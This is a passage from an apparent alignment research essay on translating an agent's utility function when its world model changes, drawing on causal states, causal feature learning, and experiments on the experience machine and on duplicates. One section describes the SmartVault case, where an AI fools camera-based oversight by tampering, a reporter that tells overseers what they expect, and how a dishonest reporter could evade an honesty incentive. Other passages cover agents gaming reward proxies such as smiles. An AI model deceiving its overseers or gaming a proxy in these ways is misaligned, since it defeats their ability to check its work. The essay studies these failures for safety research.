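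I(η(X);Y) − β I(η(X);X),

so it gives up as much as β bits of prediction to save one bit of memory. As β approaches zero, the summary approaches a minimal sufficient statistic. (*Prediction Processes* gives the limit as β approaching infinity, which would be right if β multiplied the other term.)

Even when the target includes what someone values, the statistic can discard a distinction that matters to them, because the formula measures information without weighing it by importance. For example, a heater might be on half of all nights, with a two-in-a-million chance of fire when it is on and no chance when it is off. Remembering whether it is on takes one bit and gives about a millionth of a bit of information about whether there is a fire. With β above one millionth, forgetting the heater's state scores better than remembering it, however much the owner wants to avoid a fire.

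### The circle

The obvious way to protect a utility function U is to include U itself in the target. Each state s has a definite utility, so p(u|s) is 1 for one number u and 0 for all others. Two states with different utilities give different probabilities for the target and can't share a class, so every U passes the factoring test.

This works for the old model, on which U is defined. To reduce the new model in the same way, the agent needs p(u|s) for each new state, which amounts to knowing that state's utility, and the translation was supposed to supply that. If the agent leaves U out when it reduces the new model, the two sets of classes may not match. For example, suppose the old model is the four-cell corridor with a lit or dark lamp, and the agent wants the lamp lit. With U in the target, the old model has eight classes. In the version with three lamp colours, the new model has four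 classes without U, and adding U requires deciding which colours count as lit.

All the reward-based methods above begin with a reward function on the states of the model they are reducing. So does Baisero and Amato's proposal to make the representation predict rewards as well as observations. Value equivalence has the same limitation, because two models can give the same update of v only if they share the states on which v is defined. These are good methods for shrinking a model that the agent already knows how to value. They may also help with translation by identifying which distinctions in its old model the agent needs to find in the new one.

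One way to avoid the circularity is to have the agent observe its reward. Rosas and colleagues mention in a footnote that an outcome may combine an observation with a reward signal. The signal has the same meaning in both models, so the agent can learn which new states produce it. This is essentially AIXI's approach, and de Blanc's objection that the signal is only a proxy still applies. Kosoy's rewards avoid the circularity because they assign a value to every possible environment in advance, but someone must still choose how to extend the old utility function.

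### Predicting what people would say

Developers seldom have a utility function to put in the target, so they often ask people to judge outcomes and train a system to predict the judgements. A statistic chosen to predict those judgements keeps whatever affects them and loses whatever people can't detect. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The SmartVault then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would rate most highly. Some actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage still looks perfect.

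If people judge only by the footage, then by the argument about richer targets, a state that predicts their judgements makes no distinctions beyond those in a state that predicts the footage. Both states can merge a safe diamond with a well-hidden theft. The predictor's own variables may still distinguish the two cases, because predicting the footage may require working out that someone will tamper with the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the system to report such facts honestly.

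Christiano and colleagues first consider adding a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Its developers train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, the translator looks through the positions for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
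- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and gives that answer.

The direct translator contains the kind of map from new states to old ones that utility translation needs. But the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, and differ only when a theft is too well hidden for people to notice. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

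More cameras would give the statistic more to predict, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, since a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could get around this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the footage, then answering as if that world were the real one.

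The right target would be the diamond's actual location. To train on it directly, developers would need correct labels for cases that people can't judge, which is a practical version of the same circularity.

### States that begin with goals

So far, the agent has worked out its states first and then attached values to them. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) suggest in *States as goal-directed concepts* that an agent's states come from its goals. When we are hungry, we see the objects around us as edible or inedible, and when we are cold, we see the same objects as able or unable to produce heat.

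In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) develop this into a formal theory. They take the idea from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued that people put different things under one concept when the things serve the same purpose. In the theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. A telic state is a class of distributions that the goal ranks equally. If you only want to walk to the park, every route that gets you there belongs to the same telic state. If you also want a coffee on the way, the state splits into routes that pass your favourite café and routes that don't.

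A goal always passes the factoring test on its own telic states, because they group only things that it ranks equally. But agents with different goals have different telic states, so they share no object through which to translate a utility function. Telic states also leave out the lamp behind the wall, because experiences contain only actions and observations. And the agent still needs to know which routes pass the café. Amir and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, but in an ontological crisis that model changes.

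Some philosophers go further and treat how a person divides up possibilities as part of what they value. Someone who gave up smoking years ago may still plan the working day as stretches between cigarette breaks. This division affects what they do, though their present desires don't explain it. If the division is part of their values, replacing it with predictive states would change those values even if every utility carried over correctly, and the factoring test wouldn't detect the change. This matters less for an agent with unlimited computing power, whose decisions need not depend on how it divides things up.

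Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues that some category boundaries follow what people value instead of the clusters that are useful for prediction. Weeds seem to be a good example, because no botanical property makes a plant a weed. An AI that knew all about plants but nothing about gardeners would have little reason to invent the category.

Once the target includes gardeners, the category becomes useful for predicting which plants they will pull up. But gardeners sometimes pull up plants they wouldn't want gone if they knew more, which brings back the problem with human judgements.

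A better reply is that a valued category doesn't need a predictive class of its own, because the factoring test only requires that no class contain both members and non-members of the category. A dandelion in a lawn and a rose in a flower bed differ in many ways that affect observations, so causal states can distinguish them, and the utility function can group those states in any way. This reply is less convincing for natural latents, which retain only what can be inferred from each observable alone. If the observables are two leaves from a daisy, the species can be inferred from either leaf, but whether the daisy grew in a meadow or a lawn can't.

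## Choosing between observational and interventional equivalence

Two reductions with the same target can still merge different states, because predicting the target after observing a state differs from predicting it after setting that state. A falling barometer needle is a sign of rain, but not if someone pushes it down with a finger. In causal notation, p(y|x) is the probability of y when someone observes x, and p(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when someone intervenes to set x. Two values of x are observationally equivalent if they give the same p(y|x) for every y, and interventionally equivalent if they give the same p(y|do(x)) for every y. Causal states, despite their name, merge histories that are observationally equivalent.

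### Smiles and happiness

Suppose that in all of an agent's data people smile exactly when they are happy, and that 60% of them are happy. A person's state is a pair, such as "smiling and happy", and only two of the four possible pairs occur. The agent can predict any target with two classes, one for each pair that occurs. The predictions are the same whether the agent labels the classes by smile or by mood.

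The uniqueness theorem for causal states leaves open where to put histories of probability zero, which seemed harmless because they never occur. "Smiling and unhappy" also has probability zero in these data, but it starts to occur as soon as the agent can make people smile, for example by asking them to pose for a photograph. If posing has no effect on mood, then

p(happy | smile) = 1, but p(happy | do(smile)) = 0.6.

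A utility function that gives 1 to the first class and 0 to the second now has two readings, which fit the agent's old data equally well. If utility depends on happiness, asking everyone to pose gives a utility of 0.6, the same as leaving them alone. If it depends on smiles, asking gives a utility of 1. If asking also lowers utility by 0.1, the agent will ask under the second reading but not under the first.

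This worry has a history in AI. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* recalls his objection that Hibbard's AI would end up filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a similar case with captions. Every smiling face in a set of images has "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". Once the AI can change the text, it produces unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. The mismatch in this case is between the caption and the expression, and doesn't involve anyone's feelings.

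*Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a label for a bundle of features that go together today, including a feeling, some brain chemicals, genuine smiles and survey answers. An agent that could set each feature separately would face many combinations that its old utility function never had to value.

Interventions can separate the readings, but they don't determine which one is right. After some posed smiles, the agent's states can include "smiling and unhappy", as long as mood affects something in the target, such as what the person later says about the day. The old utility function doesn't define a value for that state. The corridor agent had the same problem when two experiments agreed about the four-cell corridor but disagreed about the five-cell one.

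Anyone who builds an epsilon-transducer, which merges histories that give the same predictions under every course of action, also has to choose between observational and interventional probabilities. The choice usually makes no difference for an agent that learns from its own actions. Those actions depend only on its history and perhaps on chance, so given the history, they provide no further information about the hidden state of the world. The choice can matter for an agent that learns from someone else's records. For example, a photographer might ask only cheerful people to smile, and record the requests but not the moods. Requests to smile would then be associated with better days, and the agent could wrongly conclude that the requests made the days better. Its transducer should therefore use interventional probabilities, which describe what happens when someone sets the action.

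### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, compare the two kinds of equivalence for images that may influence some behaviour, when hidden variables may influence both. Their observational partition groups images that give the same probability of the behaviour when observed. Chalupka points out in his doctoral thesis that this partition is equivalent to a definition in Shalizi's thesis on causal states. The other partition groups images that give the same probability of the behaviour when someone changes the image and leaves everything else alone. The paper calls this the causal partition, but "interventional partition" avoids confusion with causal states.

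In their example, one fair coin decides whether an image contains a vertical bar and another decides whether it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour, which might be a neuron firing, depends on the horizontal bar and also directly on the first coin. Eberhardt, in *Causal Macro Variables*, gives probabilities that work out as follows:

| Image | Probability of the behaviour if someone sees the image | Probability if someone sets the image |
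|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0 | 0.17 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Both bars | 1 | 0.83 |

Drawing a vertical bar does not affect the first coin, which is still equally likely to have landed either way. The probability for an image without a horizontal bar is therefore the average of 0 and 0.33, whether or not someone draws a vertical bar. There are four observational classes, and each lies inside one of the two interventional classes.

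Chalupka and colleagues' Causal Coarsening Theorem states that the interventional partition of a cause is a coarsening of the observational one for all joint distributions except a set of measure zero. Their proof considers two images with different causal effects. Observing either image can give the same probability of the outcome only if the influence of the hidden variables exactly cancels the difference in effect. This condition is a polynomial equation in the probabilities, and a polynomial equation that fails anywhere fails almost everywhere. So images with different effects almost never share an observational class.

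The 2014 version doesn't work because it holds the observational partition fixed and considers all the distributions that produce it. Most distributions that make two images look alike do so by a coincidental cancellation, and in these the two images have different effects. Chalupka's thesis instead fixes the interventional partition and a confounding partition, which groups images that are equally likely whatever values the hidden variables take. This amounts to assuming that the world contains some real groupings, and that two images look alike because they belong to the same ones.

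The theorem can reduce the number of experiments needed. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, far too many to test. An experimenter can instead learn the four observational classes from existing data, test one image from each, and merge the classes that have the same effect. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) extends the theorem to continuous outcomes by sorting them into bins. Binning makes the target coarser, so any value that depends on differences within a bin is lost. (In their informal summary, the interventional partition refines the observational one, but they prove the reverse.)

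"Almost all" still allows exceptions. Suppose that half of all cases of a disease are severe, and that a drug raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 40% in severe cases and from 60% to 80% in mild ones. If doctors give it to three-quarters of the severe cases and a quarter of the mild ones, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The observational partition therefore merges taking the drug with not taking it, even though 60% would recover if everyone took it and 40% if no one did.

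A slight change to almost any of these figures would break the tie, which is why the theorem can exclude such cases. But a tie can also arise because someone is controlling the outcome. A perfect thermostat keeps a house at 20°C, so how hard the heating is working gives you no information about the indoor temperature, even though turning the heating off would soon change that temperature. People regulate many of the things they care about, so I expect exceptions to be more common among valued variables than the measure-zero result suggests.

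The theorem doesn't cover the smile case, for a different reason. It compares probabilities for every value of the cause, and the data contained no cases of "smiling and unhappy" from which to estimate a probability. If one smile in a thousand were fake, a large enough sample would normally distinguish that pair from "smiling and happy". The theorem also applies if we partition only the smile and leave the mood hidden. Smiling and not smiling then predict different things about someone's day, but forcing a smile changes nothing that depends only on mood, so the interventional partition merges the two.

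### What the interventional partition leaves out

In the example with the bars, the interventional partition drops the vertical bar, which Chalupka and colleagues call a spurious correlate because drawing one has no effect on the behaviour. But the vertical bar is the only thing in the image that shows how the first coin landed. If someone values that coin landing heads, their utility function passes the factoring test on the observational classes but fails it on the interventional classes, which put the image with no bars and the image with only a vertical bar in the same class.

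Chalupka and colleagues prove that the interventional class and the spurious correlate together form the smallest summary of the image that keeps all its information about the behaviour. An observational state therefore contains what the interventional state contains, plus evidence about hidden common causes. The two parts do not always separate cleanly. If the only possible images are all black and all white, the observational and interventional partitions may have the same two classes, but the probability of the behaviour given a black image still depends on whether someone saw the image or set it, so an agent can have the right classes and attach the wrong probabilities to them.

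Evidence about hidden causes is valuable whenever those causes affect how good an action is. Suppose a sailor's barometer reads high on nine days out of ten, when the chance of a storm is 2%, and low on the tenth, when it is 50%. Sailing is worth 10 in calm weather and −200 in a storm, and staying in port is worth 0. Moving the needle doesn't affect the weather, so the interventional partition puts all needle positions in one class. A sailor who knows only the average chance of a storm, 6.8%, expects −4.3 from sailing and never leaves port. A sailor who reads the barometer sails on the high days and expects 5.8 from each.

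An agent can use both kinds of information by conditioning on its past observations and intervening on its future actions. An epsilon-transducer does this if its probabilities describe the effects of setting those actions. It keeps the barometer reading because the reading predicts rain, and it also correctly predicts that pushing the needle won't change the weather. This seems the best default for utility translation, since most of what people care about is partly under their control.

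### Early and late deaths

Chalupka and his colleagues later extended their method to group effects as well as causes, putting two effects together if they are equally probable under every intervention. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, object that this can merge outcomes of very different value. Their example is a person deciding whether to smoke, and which brand. The table gives the probability of dying at each age if someone sets the person's smoking habit, with the person's utility in brackets. The last column can be calculated from the others.

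| | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1100) | 0.698 (2100) | 0.026 (2150) | 1772 |
| Other brand | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1050) | 0.702 (2050) | 0.024 (2145) | 1729 |
| Nothing | 0.001 (−1000) | 0.05 (1000) | 0.948 (2000) | 0.001 (2050) | 1947 |

Death before 50 and death at 90 or later have the same probability in every row, so the method merges them into one outcome. For a non-smoker their utilities are −1000 and 2050. (Causal states would not merge the two deaths for this reason, because the estate of someone who dies at 45 usually has a different future from that of someone who dies at 92.)

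Merging the outcomes doesn't affect this particular choice if the person gives the merged outcome the average of its two utilities, which is 525 for a non-smoker. Each row splits the merged outcome evenly, so all three expected utilities stay the same. But the average is safe only if no intervention can shift probability between the outcomes that were merged. Suppose a treatment let every Marlboro smoker who would have died before 50 live past 90 instead. The merged outcome would keep its probability of 0.052, so the treatment would appear to have no benefit, even though it would raise expected utility by 0.026 × 3100, or about 81.

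Kinney and Watson have the opposite complaint about causes, which they think the original method divides too finely. It separates smokers of the two cigarette brands because the brands have slightly different effects, although "smoker" would do for many purposes. Their method groups two effects if they have equal utility whatever the cause, and two causes if both or neither achieve the highest expected utility. This keeps early and late deaths separate and puts the two kinds of smoker in one class.

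Kinney and Watson's method leaves only two classes of cause, the best and the rest. It gives a smoker who can't quit no help in choosing between two brands, even though they differ by 43. The classes also depend heavily on the utility function. Kinney and Watson applied both their method and the original to 13,140 weeks of wind and sea-temperature data from the Pacific. The original found four wind patterns. With a utility function that strongly favours temperatures near 26°C, theirs found only one distinct pattern, an extreme form of the westerly winds that help cause El Niño.

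The greater drawback is that Kinney and Watson's method needs the utility function first, so using it to translate one is circular. They acknowledge the objection that the algorithm may only reproduce an agent's interests, and reply that scientific discovery is always directed at some goal. That is a fair defence of the method as a tool for science, but it doesn't remove the circularity.

### Which actions the predictions have to cover

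Even with actions that someone sets, an agent has to decide which ones to consider. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three things that a world model might predict:

- the environment channel, meaning future observations given any future actions
- the agent channel, meaning future actions given any future observations
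- the joint process, meaning the actions and observations that actually result when a particular agent meets a particular environment.

Each has its own canonical states, and in general you can't derive one set from the others. The epsilon-transducer described earlier belongs to the environment channel.

Their example is an environment with a hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with a fair coin flip, and the other leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If the readings are wrong 10% of the time, each reading of 1 multiplies by nine the odds that the bit is 1, and each reading of 0 divides them by nine. If the agent keeps leaving the bit alone, these odds can become arbitrarily large or small. Each value of the odds gives different predictions, so the environment channel has infinitely many states.

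If a simple program controls the bit by resetting it, leaving it alone once or twice, and then resetting it again, long runs of readings no longer happen, and the joint process has only five states. Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which only has to predict what follows actions that the program might take. Here it has six states, one of which is a sink for all the actions the program would never take. They prove that the other states of such a model are always functions of the joint process's states.

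This may seem to conflict with the Causal Coarsening Theorem, where moving from seeing to setting made the partition coarser. But the theorem keeps the target and the images the same and changes the kind of probability. Baltieri and colleagues keep the same kind of probability and change how many courses of action the predictions have to cover. Lengthening the list of actions can only split classes, just as enriching the target does. Adding "ask them to pose" to the list is what splits smiling from happiness. (The restricted model is not simply a shorter list, because it also records which actions the program might take next. This can separate histories that the full transducer merges.)

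The restricted model can lose information that the full one keeps. When the program is about to reset the bit, the bit's present value doesn't affect later readings, so the restricted model merges histories that leave very different beliefs about that value. With a 10% error rate, changing just the last reading changes the odds by a factor of 81. If someone wants the bit to be 1 now, their utility function fails the factoring test on the restricted model but passes on the full transducer, because the agent might still leave the bit alone and take another reading.

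The environment channel merges histories that differ only in what the agent is about to do, so a person who wants the agent to keep a promise may need the states of the agent channel or the joint process. But those states change whenever the agent changes its policy, and two agents in the same environment will usually have different ones. The states of the full environment channel are a more stable target for a utility function, though there are sometimes infinitely many of them.

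### Robust agents and things they cannot influence

There is a separate argument that capable agents will acquire interventional knowledge anyway. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that knows how the variables in its environment have been disturbed and chooses the best decision for each disturbance. They prove that, for almost all such environments, one can work out the causal relations among the variables that affect the agent's utility just from its decisions under different disturbances.

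The smile example shows roughly how. Suppose an agent scores 1 for guessing someone's mood correctly and 0 otherwise. Someone forces everyone to smile, so the agent can't judge mood from appearance. Each person also has probability q of getting news that is certain to make them unhappy. The probability that a person is happy is 0.6 × (1 − q), so a good agent guesses "happy" until q reaches 1/6 and "unhappy" after that. An agent that thought forced smiles made people happy would not switch until q reached 1/2. An observer can vary q, see where the agent switches, and calculate what effect the agent thinks a forced smile has on mood.

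Richens and Everitt show that an agent whose decisions are slightly worse than optimal must still have an approximately correct causal model. They also assume that the decision has no effect on the variables that matter, as when guessing a person's mood doesn't change it. So an agent can need interventional knowledge about things it can't affect, because the weather or other people may intervene on them.

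*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that pursue goals over many steps and do affect their environment. It shows that one can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that achieves a wide enough range of such goals, and that longer goals require a more accurate model. The agent sees the full state of the environment, so the result doesn't cover hidden variables.

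These theorems give some reason to expect that two capable agents would agree about the effects of interventions. But Richens and Everitt start with a list of variables and a utility function defined on them. If an agent's new model has no variable called "happiness", the theorem doesn't specify which of the new variables to use.

An agent can safely ignore a valued variable that it can't influence if the variable only adds its value to the value of everything else, like the lamp behind the corridor wall. The sailor can't influence the storm either, but can't safely ignore it because it changes what sailing is worth.

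Even when the values are additive, dropping the variable is risky if the agent may later gain influence over it. Before the agent in the smile example could ask anyone to pose, it had no influence over smiles or moods, and every choice it made was equally good on both readings. If it had dropped both variables then, it would have had no basis for choosing what to do once it could change one of them. The same applies when one agent passes its goals to another. A parent waiting for news of a child at sea can do nothing about the storm, but a rescue service might be able to help, and the parent would want it to look for the child even if the ship's daily radio message was still arriving.

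## Valued differences that no observation will reveal

However well an agent chooses its target and its type of equivalence, its predictive states will leave out some differences that people care about. How much this matters depends on who could ever detect the difference:

- It may be idle for the agent now. Nothing the agent is about to observe depends on it, but the agent could do something that would reveal it.
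- It may be idle for the agent for ever. No course of action open to the agent would reveal it, although somebody else may see it plainly.
- It may be idle for every observer.

Because an epsilon-transducer covers every course of action, it keeps any difference that the agent could reveal by trying.

### People who never find out

The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies happy, believing his family loved him and his colleagues respected him, when they were all pretending. Many people think his life went worse than he believed.

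He never found out, but he could have, perhaps by hiring a detective. Any evidence that made deception more likely would also have changed what he should expect the detective to report. Histories that give different probabilities of deception therefore belong to different states of the transducer, and a wish for genuine affection passes the factoring test. The wish could still fail the test on a model restricted to the actions he might take, if hiring a detective isn't one of them.

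Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, described a case with no such solution. A machine stimulates someone's brain so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank. Suppose they don't remember getting in and can do nothing that would expose the machine. A life in the tank and a real life with the same experiences then give them the same predictions, so the two lives share a state, even though anyone standing next to the tank can tell them apart.

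### Beyond the horizon

Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) describes a spaceship that leaves for a distant supercluster at nearly the speed of light. By the time its passengers have founded a colony, the universe will be expanding too fast for them ever to send a message back. Is the launch worth the effort for the sake of the people who will live there?

Suppose the agent saw the crew load either plenty of seed or too little, and the amount affects nothing else on Earth. Once the ship is out of reach, the two histories lead to the same predictions, so they share a state, even though the colonists thrive in one and starve in the other.

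An agent that adds up its utility over time can avoid this problem by counting the colony's expected value at the launch. Someone could still open the hold then, so the well-stocked ship and the badly stocked one belong to different states. The total utility stays the same, and the agent still has a reason to load enough seed.

The agent also needs a probability that the colony will do well. Unlike the 0.8 for the hidden bit, this probability can be supported by evidence. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* distinguishes things whose existence follows from well-tested general laws from things that someone adds to those laws. If you send a photon into empty space, you should believe that it still exists after it passes beyond your reach, because the equations that imply this also make many predictions that you can check. A theory in which the photon vanishes would need an extra law, which would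 make the theory longer and less probable at the outset. Similarly, harvests on Earth are evidence about harvests in the colony.

A difference that can be observed now may become unobservable later. BLDGBLOG's *The Coming Amnesia* discusses an essay by Krauss and Scherrer about astronomers 100 billion years from now. Their telescopes will show no other galaxies, because the nearby ones will have merged with the Milky Way and the rest will have passed beyond the cosmic horizon. A utility function that depends on the distant galaxies might pass the factoring test for us but fail it for them.

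### After the agent's death

Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. In her framework, rewards depend on how the environment will respond to the agent, and a destroyed robot gets no response. If the robot receives a special "dead" observation forever after it is destroyed, whatever happens to the person, then all outcomes in which it is destroyed are the same instrumental state and have the same reward.

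Suppose each step the person is alive is worth 1, and the robot gets a fixed reward d when it is dead itself. If the robot stands aside, the person survives with probability 0.1. Stepping in front of ordinary bullets raises this to 0.9, but armour-piercing bullets go straight through the robot and leave it at 0.1. The robot should step in front of ordinary bullets only. But it steps in front of both kinds if d is above 0.1, and neither if d is below 0.1.

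A reward that also depends on the remembered history would help, since the robot's history includes the kind of bullet it saw. It would have to learn from other shootings how well a robot's body stops bullets. Kosoy considers some other repairs:

- The robot could believe that it will become a ghost, which still sees the world but can't affect it. Its predictions would then depend on whether the person survives. She calls this a fragile construct.
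- The model could contain many "dead" states that look the same to the robot but have different rewards. This permits sensible self-sacrifice, but her guarantees about learning no longer apply.
- The robot could consult an outside advisor who knows which sacrifices are worthwhile. She thinks that this might bring back a guarantee, but leaves the proof to future work.

Kosoy speculates that people learn self-sacrifice from their society much as the robot would learn it from its advisor. This could explain why an individual dies for others, but not why humanity as a whole would do so, since humanity has no one outside it to act as an advisor.

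### Copies and lost pasts

Suppose a machine copies a painting so perfectly that no measurement of the two canvases can show whether the original is on the left or the right. As long as there is a record of which is which, the difference affects what people observe, because buyers will pay more for the canvas with the certificate. Once the last record is gone, the difference no longer affects what anyone will observe. An agent that watched the copying has a different history for each arrangement, but its memory doesn't change what it will observe, so its predictive state is the same for both.

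Some events never leave a record. *The Fabric of Real Things*, also by Yudkowsky, considers the claim that the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003. The claim is false, but it describes a way the world could have been, and it has no consequences that we could ever test. A world where the cake formed and one where it didn't therefore have the same predictive state.

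A reader of *Belief in the Implied Invisible* suggested a case with more at stake, a box that tortures someone for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. While the box runs, opening it would reveal the person inside, and an agent that adds up its utility over time can count the harm as it happens. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether the torture took place.

By then nobody can change it either. For an agent that simply adds up its utility, forgetting the past doesn't change its choices, as with the lamp behind the corridor wall. Forgetting matters when the past affects what is worth doing now. Suppose you were alone with a dying friend who told you whether to put roses or lilies on the grave, and you promised to do it. You may want to keep your promise, but if nothing you will observe depends on what your friend said, your predictive state won't include which flower your friend chose.

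### Experiments on originals and duplicates

There is some evidence that people have values of this kind from an early age. In Hood and Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), young children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an object they were attached to than for a favourite toy. The children were shown a machine that seemed to copy objects, but it was a conjurer's cabinet in which an accomplice placed a replica from behind a screen. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let anyone copy the object they took to bed every night, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. In a second study, children often valued a possession of Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but did not prefer the original for another kind of valuable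 object.

Newman and Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012) reports five experiments in which adults considered hypothetical duplicates of paintings, furniture and other things. People placed special value on original art partly because they saw it as a unique creative act and cared about its physical contact with the artist.

Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 American and Indian adults to imagine a machine that makes exact copies. Each participant rated one object and its copy for monetary value, how much they would like to own it and whether it belonged in a museum. These are the average scores out of 100:

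| | US, original | US, copy | India, original | India, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous artist's painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Every gap was statistically significant except the one for the sweater among Indian participants. In a repeat with 609 people, the sweater belonged to the participant's favourite living celebrity, and this time Indian participants also valued the original more. Americans still had a wider gap for the sweater and the painting, but not for the bone or the rock. So how much an object's history matters seems to depend partly on culture.

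These results don't quite show that people value idle distinctions. The participants knew which object was the original, and buyers presumably would too. Estimates of monetary value are partly predictions of what buyers will pay, and the repeat collected only such estimates. The children's bedtime objects avoid this problem because they have little resale value, but some of the children may not have believed that the copy was perfect.

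### Experiments on the experience machine

Nozick thought most people would refuse to enter the machine. When Dan Weijers asked students for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 84% chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports 71% for a similar test by Hindriks and Douven.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were mainly attached to the life they already had. In 2010 he asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine, and asked if they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that only about half wanted to leave when they knew nothing about their real life, and few did when their real life was in a prison. But in this version the machine is the familiar option, so the same attachment could favour staying.

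Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. His students advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. A small majority recommended the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replied that someone could value reality and still think Boris's extra pleasure was worth more. Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

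In a later study, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) offered American adults a place in an experience machine for themselves. In one version, all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines.

| Scenario | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original question | 79 students | 84% |
| Already in the machine, real life not described | 24 students | 54% |
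| Already in the machine, real life as a rich artist in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Already in the machine, real life in prison | 24 students | 13% |
| Advice to Boris, machine more enjoyable | 77 students | 45% |
| Advice to Boris, both lives equally happy | 81 adults | 90% |
| Place in a more enjoyable machine | 140 adults | 58% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 adults | 32% |

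The figures vary so much largely because the questions differ. Most of the scenarios test whether contact with reality is worth more than something else, such as pleasure or familiarity. The factoring test depends only on whether it has any value when everything else is equal, and Rowland's scenario comes closest to testing that. Of the eight people who chose the machine for Boris, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. But Rowland made the two lives equal in happiness, not in every experience, so Boris might still notice many differences between them.

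The drop from 58% to 32% in Weijers's later study suggests that people value reality in good part for the people in it. But that version also changes what participants would experience. Life outside would be lonelier, and the machine would provide enhanced versions of the family and friends they had lost.

Answers to strange hypothetical questions are also weak evidence of what people would do, or of what they would want after more thought. Weijers has found that people without philosophical training confidently say whether events they never experience can affect how well their lives go, then often contradict themselves when asked about being insulted behind their backs. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the reluctance to enter the experience machine partly to bias and risk aversion, and notes that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

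Rowland's result is good evidence that most people will give weight to an unobservable difference when a question isolates it, but it provides little evidence about how many of their values depend on such differences. Kosoy's example of the malaria donor is closer to ordinary life, and people do make such gifts. But aid workers and the families concerned can see the result, so it is unobservable only to the donor.

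### Ways to recover the difference

One might reply that almost everything leaves a trace. Liars remember their lies, and the theft of a painting leaves fingerprints and bank transfers. An exact epsilon-transducer keeps any difference that changes a probability, however slightly, so values that depend on events that leave no trace may be rare.

This is a good reply for exact states, but agents will usually have to use approximate ones. As in the earlier heater example, a compressed summary drops details that carry little information, even when a lot depends on them. It would probably drop a faint trace of an old lie. The conditions for a natural latent are even harder to meet, because the trace would have to show up clearly in each observable separately.

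Another approach is to include other people's observations in the target. The colonists know whether they are starving, and the bodyguard's client will find out whether the sacrifice worked, so the agent's states would no longer be able to merge the outcomes.

Adding another observer's observations to the target is easy if the observer can report back, because the reports are already among the agent's possible observations. The colonists can't report back, so what they see is a latent in the agent's model. When the agent adopts a new model, it must first work out which parts of that model are colonists and what counts as their seeing something. The agent's own sensor symbols were used as a target because they needed no translation. Adding unreachable observers loses that advantage, although identifying an observer in the new model may be easier than translating the original value directly.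 Adding observers also doesn't help with the chocolate cake, which nobody saw.

It is also possible that people only seem to care about hidden differences. We might dislike being deceived because deceptions tend to be discovered, and prefer originals because they hold their market value. If so, an agent that serves us could ignore any difference that no observation will ever reveal, and we would lose nothing.

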